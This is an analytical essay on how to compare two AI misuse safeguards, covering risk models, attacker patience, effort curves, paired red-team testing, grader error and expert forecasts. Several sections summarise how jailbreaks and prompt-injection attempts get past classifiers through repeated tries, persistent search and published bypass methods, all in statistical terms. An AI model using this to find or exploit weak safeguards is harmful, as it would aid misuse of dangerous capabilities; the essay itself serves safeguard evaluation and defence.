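Suppose B is ready now, A needs another year of development, and the developer compares them over three years. If the baseline risk stays constant, B removes 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 years' worth of it and A removes 2 × 0.60 = 1.20, so B is ahead. If the baseline doubles each year, the risks in the three years are 1, 2 and 4 times the first year's. B then removes 0.45 × 7 = 3.15 times the first year's risk and A removes 0.60 × 6 = 3.60, so A is ahead. A overtakes B when the baseline grows by more than about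 30% a year.

The level of the baseline still cancels here, but its growth does not. Growth of 30% a year is not extreme, since the median respondents in the survey on AI-enabled worms thought that one hypothetical advance in AI would roughly triple the risk. The length of the comparison matters too. With a constant baseline, A catches up with B after four years, which is useful only if the developer is still using the safeguard by then.

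### How little separation it takes

The formula for the probability that A removes more divides A's lead, 0.288, by the uncertainty in the difference between the two logarithms. An input with standard deviation s on the logarithmic scale adds

2 × s² × (1 − ρ)

to the variance of that difference, where ρ is now the correlation between the values of this one input under A and under B. A shared input has ρ = 1 and adds nothing. A fully separate input has ρ = 0 and adds 2s².

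The fractions removed each have s = 0.111, so together they add 0.025 to the variance. Each of the three wide inputs in the running example (attempts, chance of success and harm) is uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, so s = ln(10) / 1.645 = 1.40. If one of them is fully separate, with the same median for both options, it adds 2 × 1.40² = 3.92. The total variance is then 3.94, which gives a standard deviation of 1.99. The lead is 0.145 standard deviations, and Φ(0.145) is 56%.

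| Correlation of the one separate input | 90% range for the ratio of its two values | Probability that A removes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | Exactly 1 | 97% |
| 0.99 | A factor of 1.4 either way | 87% |
| 0.9 | A factor of 2.8 either way | 67% |
| 0 (fully separate) | A factor of 26 either way | 56% |

Two shared inputs cannot compensate for one wide separate input, because they add no variance but do not remove any either. The probability is 53% when all three inputs are separate. Cancelling two of them raises it by only three percentage points, and most of the benefit comes from cancelling the last one.

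The middle column is the easiest to use, because a ratio is easier to think about than a correlation. If an analyst is 90% sure that the two values of an input are within a factor of 1.3 of each other, the probability that A removes more is 90%. If the factor is 2, that probability falls to 74%.

These figures assume that the separate input is equally likely to favour either safeguard. With deterrence, the analyst often knows which safeguard it is likely to favour. Entering deterrence as the share of attempts deterred, as before, keeps the separate uncertainty small.

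### Experts who disagree about a shared input

Someone might object that calling an input shared ignores disagreement about its value. If one expert expects one attempt a year and another expects 100, it seems wrong that the analyst can report a 97% probability without deciding between them.

The experts still disagree about how much harm each safeguard prevents, but they agree on the ranking because each of them, using their own number for both safeguards, finds that A prevents more. In their simulations, Murray and colleagues draw every factor from one expert before moving on to another, which keeps each expert's beliefs together. The same practice works for comparing safeguards. An analyst who used the first expert's number for A and the second expert's for B would be relying on a combination of assumptions that neither expert holds.

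The objection is right, though, when experts disagree about whether an input has the same value for both safeguards. If one expert thinks an identity check would scare off half of all attackers and another thinks it would scare off none, treating attempts as shared assumes the second is right. Calling an input shared is a factual claim, so each input needs its own reason. Attackers' inability to tell which classifier is running is a reason to treat attempts as shared, but a lack of data on deterrence is not.

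Assuming the same value for both safeguards will be harder to justify for attempts than for most other inputs. John and colleagues note that analysts can often use data to estimate how well a defence stops an attack, but need a theory of the attacker's mind to estimate how it changes the decision to attack. An analyst who is unsure should therefore relax the assumption and see whether the ranking changes. In the running example, suppose A deters nobody. The probability that A removes more risk is 97% if B also deters nobody, but falls to about 89% if B deters 10% of attempts, 70% if it deters 20%, and 42% if it deters 30%. Experts who agree that B deters at most a tenth of attempts can still rank A first, even if they disagree by a factor of 100 about how many attempts there are.

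## Check that each shared input acts on both safeguards in the same way

Attackers' patience, like their skill, can be the same against both safeguards and still determine which one is better, because a few extra weeks might get an attacker past A but not past B. Describing each safeguard by a single fraction of risk it removes leaves out this effect, so the analyst needs a model in which success depends on how long the attacker keeps trying.

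### The uplift model

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several outside groups built such a model into the example safety case whose red-team tests came up earlier. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, this one feeds the results of red-team tests into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the safeguards dissuade misuse. The attackers in the example are novices who want an AI assistant's help to develop a dangerous pathogen. The model is:

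risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the expected number of attempts per year and D the expected damage per success, the N and H of the simpler model.
- t is the time an attacker invests in an attempt, and f(t) is its probability density, which describes how common each level of patience is.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t.

The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, from the least patient to the most. The analyst first calculates the background risk using p0, the success curve for attackers who have no AI assistant, then recalculates the risk using the curve for attackers who have the assistant and face its safeguards. The difference is the uplift, or the extra harm due to the assistant.

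The paper's formula for the risk without AI uses the curve for an unguarded assistant, but under the paper's definitions it should use p0. This looks like a slip. With the printed version, the uplift would be the risk from a guarded assistant minus the risk from an unguarded one, so it could never be above zero.

Experts estimate the unguarded curve, pU, from tests of what the assistant can do. They also estimate Q, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day. Testers then measure the effort curve E(r), the time a misuser must spend to get r harmful requests answered despite the safeguard. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). If a tester does something that would lead to a ban, the tester carries on and the developer adds the time a ban would have taken up.

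The effort curve delays the attacker's progress:

p(r/Q + E(r)) = pU(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes two requests a day, so getting 40 answers from the unguarded assistant takes 20 days. If evading the safeguard for those requests adds 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. Under the equation, a strong safeguard can leave an attacker worse off than having no assistant. A sensible attacker would then stop using the assistant, so p should never fall below p0.

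The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the number of attempts is fixed, which rules out deterrence. It assumes that attempts are independent and that none succeeds in less than two weeks. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without a safeguard, at a fixed number per day, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The paper acknowledges that some of these assumptions are false, but argues that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

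Cautious assumptions are reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to show that the risk from one system stays below a fixed threshold. They can mislead in a comparison, because they may overstate the risk under one safeguard more than under the other. For example, the testers are allowed to try the requests in any order and look for the easiest, while a real attacker needs particular answers. If A protects every request equally and B leaves a tenth of them almost unprotected, this rule makes B look worse than it would be against an attacker who also needs the well-protected answers.

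### Two effort curves

With both safeguards in the model, B's remaining risk minus A's is

a × D × ∫ [pB(t) − pA(t)] f(t) dt

As in the simpler model, a and D cannot change the sign, and the background risk drops out. Attackers' patience, f(t), is also shared, but it is inside the integral, where it weights the gap between the two success curves at each t. If the gap is positive at some times and negative at others, the ranking of the safeguards depends on how patient attackers are.

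Suppose A takes an attacker 30 days to get past and no extra time after that, while B takes one day for every request. Without a safeguard, the attacker would get two answers a day.

| Days invested | Requests answered under A | Requests answered under B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 45 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 | 120 | 60 |

A is better against attackers who give up before day 45, and B is better against those who continue longer. The effort curves cross at 30 requests, which take the attacker 30 days under either safeguard.

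If A's curve were higher at every number of requests, attackers would have fewer answers under A however long they had worked. More answers never lower the chance of success, so pA(t) would never be above pB(t). An analyst could therefore rank A at least as high as B without knowing anything about the distribution of patience, f(t).

Effort also varies with luck and skill, so E(r) is a range of possible times, and a higher average is not enough. The order holds for any patience only if, for every r and t, the chance of getting r answers within time t is no higher under A than under B. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which teams tried to slip instructions past three detectors guarding an AI system. Teams that succeeded needed on average 89 tries against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker and 506 against a language model acting as a judge, and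 the order was the same at all four levels of the contest. But the standard deviations were larger than the averages at every level, so a few teams that needed very many tries had a large effect on the averages. The averages therefore don't show which detector is best against somebody who gives up after 20 tries. They also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they probably understate the strength of any detector that made many teams give up.

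Even when one safeguard is clearly stronger than another, the difference may matter little. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes tests of two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the second's. But an attacker who works eight hours a day for 60 days has 480 hours, and 7 hours is 1.5% of that. If the attacker loses no more time afterwards, neither safeguard changes the chance of success much. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, so the protection may be greater than these figures suggest. Still, an analyst has to compare evasion time with the length of the whole project before concluding that a forty-fold difference is important.

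### Evidence that the order can change

Curves cross easily when some requests are much better protected than others. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper about tests of techniques for getting past safeguards, gives the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^K

where p is the chance per attempt. If p is 1%, the chance of success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts. Suppose this applies to every request under A, while B leaves 5% of requests open and blocks the other 95% however often the attacker tries. After one attempt, the attacker has answers to 1% of requests under A and 5% under B, so A looks five times as good. By the sixth attempt A has let through 5.9%, and by the ninetieth 60%. B is still at 5%.

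Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried 159 harmful requests on the model GPT-4.1-mini and found that the ranking of two attack methods reversed as the number of attempts grew. One method succeeded less often than the other on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, against 75% for the other. The study compares attacks rather than safeguards, but the same arithmetic applies. Success after many attempts depends heavily on how many requests are nearly impossible to get answered, and the average success rate on the first attempt is a poor guide to that number. With 100 attempts per request, the researchers' method could still estimate the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared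 with 12 for a simple extrapolation.

Persistent attempts can produce very different results from single ones. In tests reported in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), individual attempts rarely succeeded in any domain, but a persistent automated search could succeed in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry, and in fewer than half within them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing several attempt limits before the test and reporting the results at each. Otherwise, a developer could pick the limit at which its preferred safeguard looks best.

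The type of attack can also change which safeguard ranks higher. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how attack success varies with the computing power attackers use. It compared a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. Within ten steps, one type of attack succeeded on 36% of requests to the original model and 67% of requests to the safety-trained version. The extra training helped against two other types, lowering their success rates within ten steps from 98% to 75% and from 86% to 83%.

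A ranking is still possible if attackers can use all three types and choose the best one for each model. Their best result would then be 98% against the original and 83% against the safety-trained version, so the training helps. But if some attackers can use only the type that works better on the trained version, the ranking again depends on the mix of attackers.

In the same study, three successive versions of another model, Tulu 3, ranked in the same order under all three types of attack. The attacks succeeded on 31%, 42% and 50% of requests to the earliest version, 52%, 75% and 67% to the next, and 54%, 79% and 90% to the last. The earliest version is therefore the most robust under any mix of these attacks. The order of the later two is less certain, because one type of attack had nearly equal success against both (52% and 54%).

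### Patient and impatient attackers

A simple case with two groups shows how to calculate the effect of a mix. Suppose A stops 90% of attacks by impatient attackers but only 10% of attacks by persistent ones, while B stops 50% of both. Let w be the share of attempts that would otherwise succeed that come from impatient attackers, and suppose every success does the same harm. The fractions removed are then

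eA = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

eB = 0.5

A removes more risk only if w is above 0.5. The baseline risk still cancels, but w does not.

Now compare this with a pair in which A stops 90% of impatient and 40% of persistent attackers, and B stops 50% and 30%.

| Share of would-be successes from impatient attackers | Crossing pair: A | Crossing pair: B | Steady pair: A | Steady pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
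| 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 25% | 30% | 50% | 52.5% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| 75% | 70% | 50% | 77.5% | 45% |
| 100% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

In the steady pair, A is ahead for every mix because it is better against each group separately. Depending on the mix, A's fraction ranges from 1.33 to 1.8 times B's. The same reasoning works for any number of groups, and for groups that differ in skill or type of attack instead of patience.

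The share w counts attempts that would succeed, not attackers, so it can differ greatly from the share of attackers who are impatient. Suppose 90% of attempts come from impatient people, but a persistent person is 20 times as likely to succeed. For every 100 attempts, the impatient contribute 90 units of success and the persistent 10 × 20 = 200, so w is 90/290, or 31%, and B removes more risk. A would remove more if persistent attackers were less than nine times as likely to succeed. If persistent attackers also do more harm per success, the analyst should weight their successes by that harm, which favours B further.

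Reporting only one average can hide the problem. If 62.5% of the would-be successes in the test came from impatient testers, A's measured fraction would be 0.60, as in the running example. If impatient attackers accounted for 40% of real would-be successes, A's actual fraction would be 0.42. The example's 90% interval of 0.50 to 0.72 would be too narrow if it covered only measurement error and not the difference between testers and real attackers.

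### Overlap with existing safeguards

Most developers would add A or B to a system that already has some safeguards. Those safeguards are the same whether the developer chooses A or B, but they may make one of the two largely redundant.

For example, of 100 attacks that would succeed on an unprotected system, the existing safeguard might stop 50, while A alone would stop 60 and B alone would stop 45. If the existing safeguard catches half of the attacks that A would stop and half of those that B would stop, adding A stops 30 more attacks and adding B stops 22.5 more. The ratio of A to B is still 1.33, so the overlap cancels out.

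But suppose that 45 of A's 60 are among the attacks the developer already stops, and only 10 of B's 45 are. A then adds 15 and B adds 35. If oA and oB are the overlapping shares, A adds more only when

(1 − oA) / (1 − oB) > 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

If B does not overlap at all, A loses its lead once a quarter of what it stops is already covered.

AISI found that safeguards protect against some kinds of request much better than others, so existing protection could overlap more with one new safeguard than with another. For example, some monitoring models cover only one category, such as biology. A new biology classifier may therefore duplicate more of the existing protection than a new hacking classifier would, although the baseline risks in the two areas would also differ.

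The same problem arises when the analyst measures protection in hours. Suppose the existing safeguard takes an attacker 20 hours to get past, A alone takes 30 and B alone takes 15. If work spent on the existing safeguard also counts towards A, the two together take 30 hours, so A adds 10. If B needs separate work, the total is 35 hours, so B adds 15. The example safety case separately measures the time attackers lose to account bans and adds it to the time the rest of the attack takes, which is correct only if the two don't share work in this way.

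The baseline risk already includes the effect of existing safeguards, so a fraction measured on an unprotected system is a fraction of the wrong baseline. Testing A and B with the existing safeguards switched on avoids this error.

### Safeguards that weaken with use

The number of attackers can still affect the comparison if safeguards get weaker as more people try to get past them. AISI expects new methods of evading safeguards to emerge during deployment, and expects more people to try. Many of these people may mean no harm, but if they publish a method, an attacker can use it.

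Suppose each person who probes the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a lasting way past A and a 1 in 10,000 chance for B. Once somebody finds one, everyone can use it and the safeguard stops nothing. After n people have probed the system, the expected fractions removed are

A: 0.60 × 0.999^n

B: 0.45 × 0.9999^n

A starts ahead, but B overtakes it after about 320 people have probed the system. After 1,000, the expected fractions are 0.22 for A and 0.41 for B. A's early lead keeps it ahead in total harm prevented until about 680 people have probed the system, if attacks are spread evenly over that period.

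The result changes if the developer repairs each hole. If a repair takes a month and the search then starts again, A stays ahead in the long run provided fewer than about 385 people probe the system each month. If repairs take a quarter of that time, the limit is four times as high. Quicker repairs help A more because it fails more often.

A hole in a safeguard also does not restore the full risk at once if attackers need weeks or months to finish an attack. In one simulation in the example safety case, a method that completely defeated the safeguards took three months to push the yearly risk over the chosen limit. That result depends on invented parameters and slow attacks. If an attacker could cause the harm in a day, there would be little or no delay.

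### Finding the break-even value

An analyst rarely knows the true patience of attackers or the number of people who will probe a system. The ranking may still be firm if no believable value would reverse it. The procedure is as follows:

1. List the shared inputs that did not cancel, such as patience, skill, overlap and the number of people probing.
2. Write down a plausible range for each, before looking at which safeguard wins.
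3. Move one input across its range while holding the others at their central values. Use the same value for A and B each time, and recalculate both fractions.
4. If the order reverses, find the break-even value.
5. Compare that value with the evidence. If it is hard to believe, keep the ranking. If it is well within the plausible range, report the ranking as conditional or find better data.
6. Repeat the exercise with several inputs moving together.

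The invented cases above would lead to different verdicts. For probing, the break-even value is about 320 people. A popular assistant would attract far more, so B is the better choice for a long deployment without repairs. For overlap, the break-even value is 25%, and a developer can check the actual overlap by testing A with the existing safeguards on. For the crossing pair, the break-even point is an even split between impatient and persistent attackers, so the ranking is not firm without good evidence on who the successful attackers would be.

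Moving several inputs together matters because a lead can survive each change alone but not the combination. If existing safeguards already cover 15% of what A stops and none of what B stops, A's fraction falls from 0.60 to 0.51, still above B's 0.45. If instead 150 people probe the system, A is at 0.52 and B at 0.44. With both changes, A is at 0.439 and B at 0.443, so B is slightly ahead even though each input is well short of its own break-even value.

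The same reasoning applies to published rankings. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four AI models by the cost of finding an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. That cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

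These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of working attacks by about ten. If ten times as many working attacks means a tenth of the search cost, expertise could reverse the order of Grok and Gemini, whose costs differ by a factor of about five at most. A tenfold reduction would not close the gap between Gemini and the two strongest models, which is at least a factor of 47, so that part of the ranking is firmer. However, nobody knows how much expertise would help against models on which the testers found nothing.

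Analysts can also automate the search for reversals. In *A Methodology for Robust Comparative Life Cycle Assessments Incorporating Uncertainty*, Gregory, Noshadravan and colleagues (2016) compare the environmental impact of products, using road pavements as their example. They simulate a wide range of scenarios, then use an algorithm to group them and find where one product is clearly better. Where neither is, they improve the data on the most influential inputs and run the comparison again. For safeguards, the output might be a rule such as "choose A if overlap is below 15% and the developer repairs holes within a week", which a developer could apply without knowing how many attacks to expect.

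## Collect evidence on both safeguards under the same conditions

Once the shared inputs cancel, most of the remaining uncertainty lies in the fractions that A and B remove. Tests can narrow it, but only if both safeguards are tested under the same conditions. If testers spend two weeks attacking A and two days attacking B, the difference in testing time will affect the results more than the difference between the safeguards.

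A fair test holds the following conditions equal:

- The AI model behind the safeguard, because a more capable model gives more dangerous answers whenever a safeguard fails.
- The harmful requests that testers try to get answered.
- The testers. Each one should attack both safeguards, half of them starting with A and half with B, because people learn from their first attempt.
- The time and the number of tries allowed.
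- The grader that decides which answers are harmful.
- The rate at which the safeguard refuses honest users, because a safeguard that refuses almost everything is very hard to beat.

Equal time is the hardest of these conditions to check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated from usage logs that outside testers had spent 4,720 hours attacking one of Anthropic's safeguards, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

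### A paired test with 1,000 requests

Suppose testers send the same 1,000 harmful requests to a system guarded by A and then to the same system guarded by B. They get 40 harmful answers under A and 60 under B, or 4% and 6%. The standard error measures how much each rate would typically vary if the testers repeated the test with new samples of requests. For a harmful-answer rate s and n requests, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), which gives 0.62 percentage points for A and 0.75 for B.

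If the testers had used a separate set of 1,000 requests for each safeguard, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.62² + 0.75²), or 0.97 points. The 95% interval for A's lead would run from 0.1 to 3.9 points, so the evidence that A is better would be weak.

With the same requests, part of the luck is shared. A request that slips past A is often one that slips past B too, so a sample with many easy requests raises both rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard statistical remedy to AI testing:

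standard error of the difference = √(SEA² + SEB² − 2ρ × SEA × SEB)

SEA and SEB are the two separate standard errors, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes on the same request. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.70 points and the interval narrows to between 0.6 and 3.4 points. Testers who gave each safeguard a separate set of requests would need nearly 2,000 requests per safeguard to get an interval this narrow.

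The counts behind a correlation of about 0.5 show where the gain comes from:

| | B held | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A held | 926 | 34 |
| A failed | 14 | 26 |

Only the 48 requests on which the safeguards differed can help rank them. Only B failed on 34 of these, and only A failed on 14. If the safeguards were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Miller also gives a formula for choosing the number of requests in advance. With these figures, a paired test needs about 950 requests to detect a true difference of 2 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. Telling 4% from 5% requires about 3,400.

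These calculations treat the requests as independent. If the 1,000 requests are 100 questions each worded ten ways, the test provides much less information than 1,000 independent requests would. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical AI testing pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true here, the real standard error would be between 1.2 and 1.7 points, and A's lead could be due to chance.

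Testers can reduce another kind of noise, the variation in a model's answers from one try to the next, by sending each request several times and averaging the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument* also compares two samples from the same model, and a clear difference between them means something is wrong with the test.

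The more safeguards a developer compares, the stronger the evidence needed for each difference between them. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

The testers still have to convert the success rates into the fraction of risk each safeguard removes. Suppose 10% of the requests get harmful answers with neither safeguard, and that harm falls in proportion to the success rate. A, with a 4% success rate, then removes 0.60 of the risk, and B, with 6%, removes 0.40, a ratio of 1.5. If every request succeeds with neither safeguard, the fractions are 0.96 and 0.94, and the ratio is only 1.02. A is ahead in both cases, so the testers can rank the safeguards without knowing the success rate with neither,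 but they need a third run without safeguards to find the ratio.

### When a grader's mistakes cancel

The grader is usually another AI model, and it makes mistakes. Let s be the true success rate, c the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the rate it will report on average:

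reported rate = c × s + f × (1 − s)

The table applies this to true rates of 4% and 6%.

| Grader | Reported for A | Reported for B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Misses 25% of harmful answers under both | 3% | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| Also adds about 2 points of false alarms to both | 5% | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| Misses 25% under A and 50% under B, no false alarms | 3% | 3% | 1 |

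If the grader flags harmful answers at rate c and harmless ones at rate f, and these rates are the same for both safeguards, the reported difference is (c − f) times the true one. The order is therefore right on average as long as c is greater than f. Missed harmful answers alone don't change the ratio between the safeguards' reported rates of harmful answers. A low rate of false alarms barely changes the difference but moves the ratio toward 1.

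In the last row, the grader is worse at spotting harm under B, and A's lead disappears. Increasing the number of requests would not restore it.

A grader can be equally accurate overall on two systems and still favour one. Chouldechova and colleagues give an invented case in which both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

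Real graders have similar faults. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook one model's safe behaviour for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that AI graders favour their own output. A grader's error rate can also differ between two safeguards. If A refuses outright while B cuts an answer off halfway, the grader has to judge fragments only under B, and it may judge them badly.

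To correct for the grader's errors, people can check a sample of its decisions separately for each safeguard. The analyst can then estimate the true rate of harmful answers as (reported rate − f) / (c − f), where c is the share of harmful answers the grader flags and f is the share of harmless answers it flags. But missed harm is hard to measure precisely because harmful answers are rare. A random sample of 200 answers under A would contain about eight harmful ones. If the grader missed two of them, the estimated miss rate would be 25%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

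### Success rates from different studies

A's success rate from one published study may not be comparable with B's from another, though using published rates would take less work. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing such rates. It must make sense to compare the quantities being estimated, and each reported rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken violating the first condition to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one in a medical trial.

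That breach can happen even within a single study. In one that they examined, a new attack method scored 89% and an established one scored 31%. The researchers counted the new method as successful if it produced at least one harmful answer in 392 tries, but judged the established method on a single answer. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from those two figures.

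Another study reported the best of about 50 tries for each of 17 attack methods. On one of the safer models, the top method scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues scored 83% on that model by repeating the unmodified requests 50 times, though they used a different grader, so the results are not strictly comparable either.

The requests can also be unsuitable for the test. The same study had a set of 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten on political activities and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. With such a set, a safeguard that correctly lets harmless questions through looks weaker than one that blocks them.

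They also found that studies often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the published code. Nobody can correct the figures afterwards unless the original researchers kept very detailed logs, so an analyst comparing A and B will usually have to run a new test.

### Anthropic's old and new classifiers

Anthropic has published two kinds of comparison. In the first, Sharma and colleagues compared a safeguard with no safeguard. They trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons, then tested a system with and without them on a set of attacks kept out of the training data. The share of attempts that the system did not refuse fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them. If harm fell in proportion, the fraction removed would be at least 0.94. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the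 cost of running the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two safeguards. The older one used separate classifiers to read the user's requests and the model's answers. The newer one used a single "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. Human testers looked for bypass methods that would work across eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions.

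| | Older system | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack protocol and eight questions | Same | Same |
| Grading method | Same | Same |
| Refusal rate set on a public set of conversations | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |

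The two safeguards protected different models and received different amounts of testing. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the model matters little, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. They account for the unequal testing by comparing vulnerabilities found per query. This is reasonable if testers find vulnerabilities at a steady rate, but the rate could fall once they have found the easy ones, or rise as they learn.

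Small counts are a bigger problem. The older system's rate is 2.1 times the newer one's, but the newer rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the finds were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is roughly 0.6 to 13, so this test alone does not establish which system is less vulnerable.

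Later results in the same paper strengthen the case. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to a cheaper two-stage version and one in 198,000 queries to the final system. Together, the three newer systems had eight in 993,000 queries. A contrast with the older system at least that strong would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But the pooled results come from different conditions, because the researchers changed the questions and the testers' rewards for the two-stage version.

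Cunningham and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the paired design. They gave several classifiers the same recorded attacks, about 7,000 exchanges, and set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the public conversations. One classifier was a probe, a detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity and needs very little compute. It let fewer attacks through than the smaller of two conventional classifiers and almost matched the larger one. Because all the classifiers were given the same answers, the grader's verdict on each answer was the same for all of them.

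Recorded attacks cannot adapt, though. Real attackers would look for the weak points of whichever classifier they faced, and attacks recorded against one classifier may miss the weak points of another. A developer would therefore want A to outperform the other classifier both on recorded attacks, which allow a more precise comparison, and against live testers, who can try new attacks.

### Asking each expert about both safeguards

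No test can show how many people an identity check would deter, so some of the evidence has to come from experts. Each expert should judge both safeguards. Suppose three experts estimate the harm that A and B would prevent in a year:

| | Prevented by A | Prevented by B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | $2 million | $1.5 million | 1.33 |
| Second expert | $60 million | $40 million | 1.5 |
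| Third expert | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | 1.25 |

Their estimates for A differ by a factor of 750, but their ratios are similar. If the analyst had asked only the first expert about A and only the third about B, B would have seemed 600 times as good.

The analyst can also ask for the ratio directly, so the experts don't have to guess the number of attackers. It helps to ask for the separate estimates too, so that an expert who says "twice as much" but whose estimates imply a ratio of 1.2 can reconsider.

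*Scalable Delphi* (2026) offers some evidence that a judge's bias can cancel out in a comparison. Panels of AI models estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed with the help of AI systems of different strengths. One panel's estimates were systematically higher than a human panel's, with an average difference of 12.8 percentage points, but both panels ranked the tasks in the same order.

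Asking experts to rate a risk's severity with and without mitigation is less informative than asking what fraction of the risk mitigation would remove. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks, first assuming business as usual and then assuming practical efforts to reduce them. Expected severity fell for all 24 and tended to fall further for risks that started higher. The researchers could not tell whether experts thought mitigation worked better on those risks or whether the higher ratings had more room to fall.

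The most relevant forecasts for misuse are in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. This rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

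Taken at face value, the two measures together remove about 89% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). This figure is calculated from medians, so the typical expert's own fraction could be different. It also doesn't show which measure reduces the risk more.

Medians cannot show whether the experts agreed more about the safeguards than about the level of risk. Forecasters disagree widely about the level. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the same institute of 77 forecasters, who estimated the risk of a similar outbreak. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the results of a laboratory trial and each other's answers.

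The best evidence on agreement about safeguards is still the small survey on computer worms, whose respondents differed widely on how much each policy would help. An analyst should therefore measure how far experts agree on the ratio of A to B, rather than assume they agree on it more than they do on the risk.

### Carrying a fraction to another setting

A test yields a fraction for one model, one set of requests and one group of testers, but the developer needs to know the fraction for next year's attackers. Doctors have the same problem when they apply a trial's result to patients whose risk differs from the participants'. Medical statisticians disagree about whether relative effects, such as a halving of deaths, vary less between groups of patients than absolute effects do.

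A hypothetical trial that Chouldechova and colleagues use for another purpose shows why the choice of measure matters. Three-year survival is 40% with the standard treatment and 65% with the new one, so deaths fall from 60% to 35%. The same effect can be described as a 25-percentage-point drop in deaths, a 42% cut in deaths, or a 62.5% rise in survival. Among healthier patients, of whom only 10% would die under the standard treatment, a 42% cut would leave 5.8% dying. A 25-point drop would be impossible, and so would a 62.5% rise in survival, since 146% of patients would have to survive. At most one of the three effects can be the same in both groups, and the trial alone does not show whether any of them is.

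A can still rank above B even if both fractions change. But as with attackers' patience and skill, the order can reverse if the new setting weakens A more than B.

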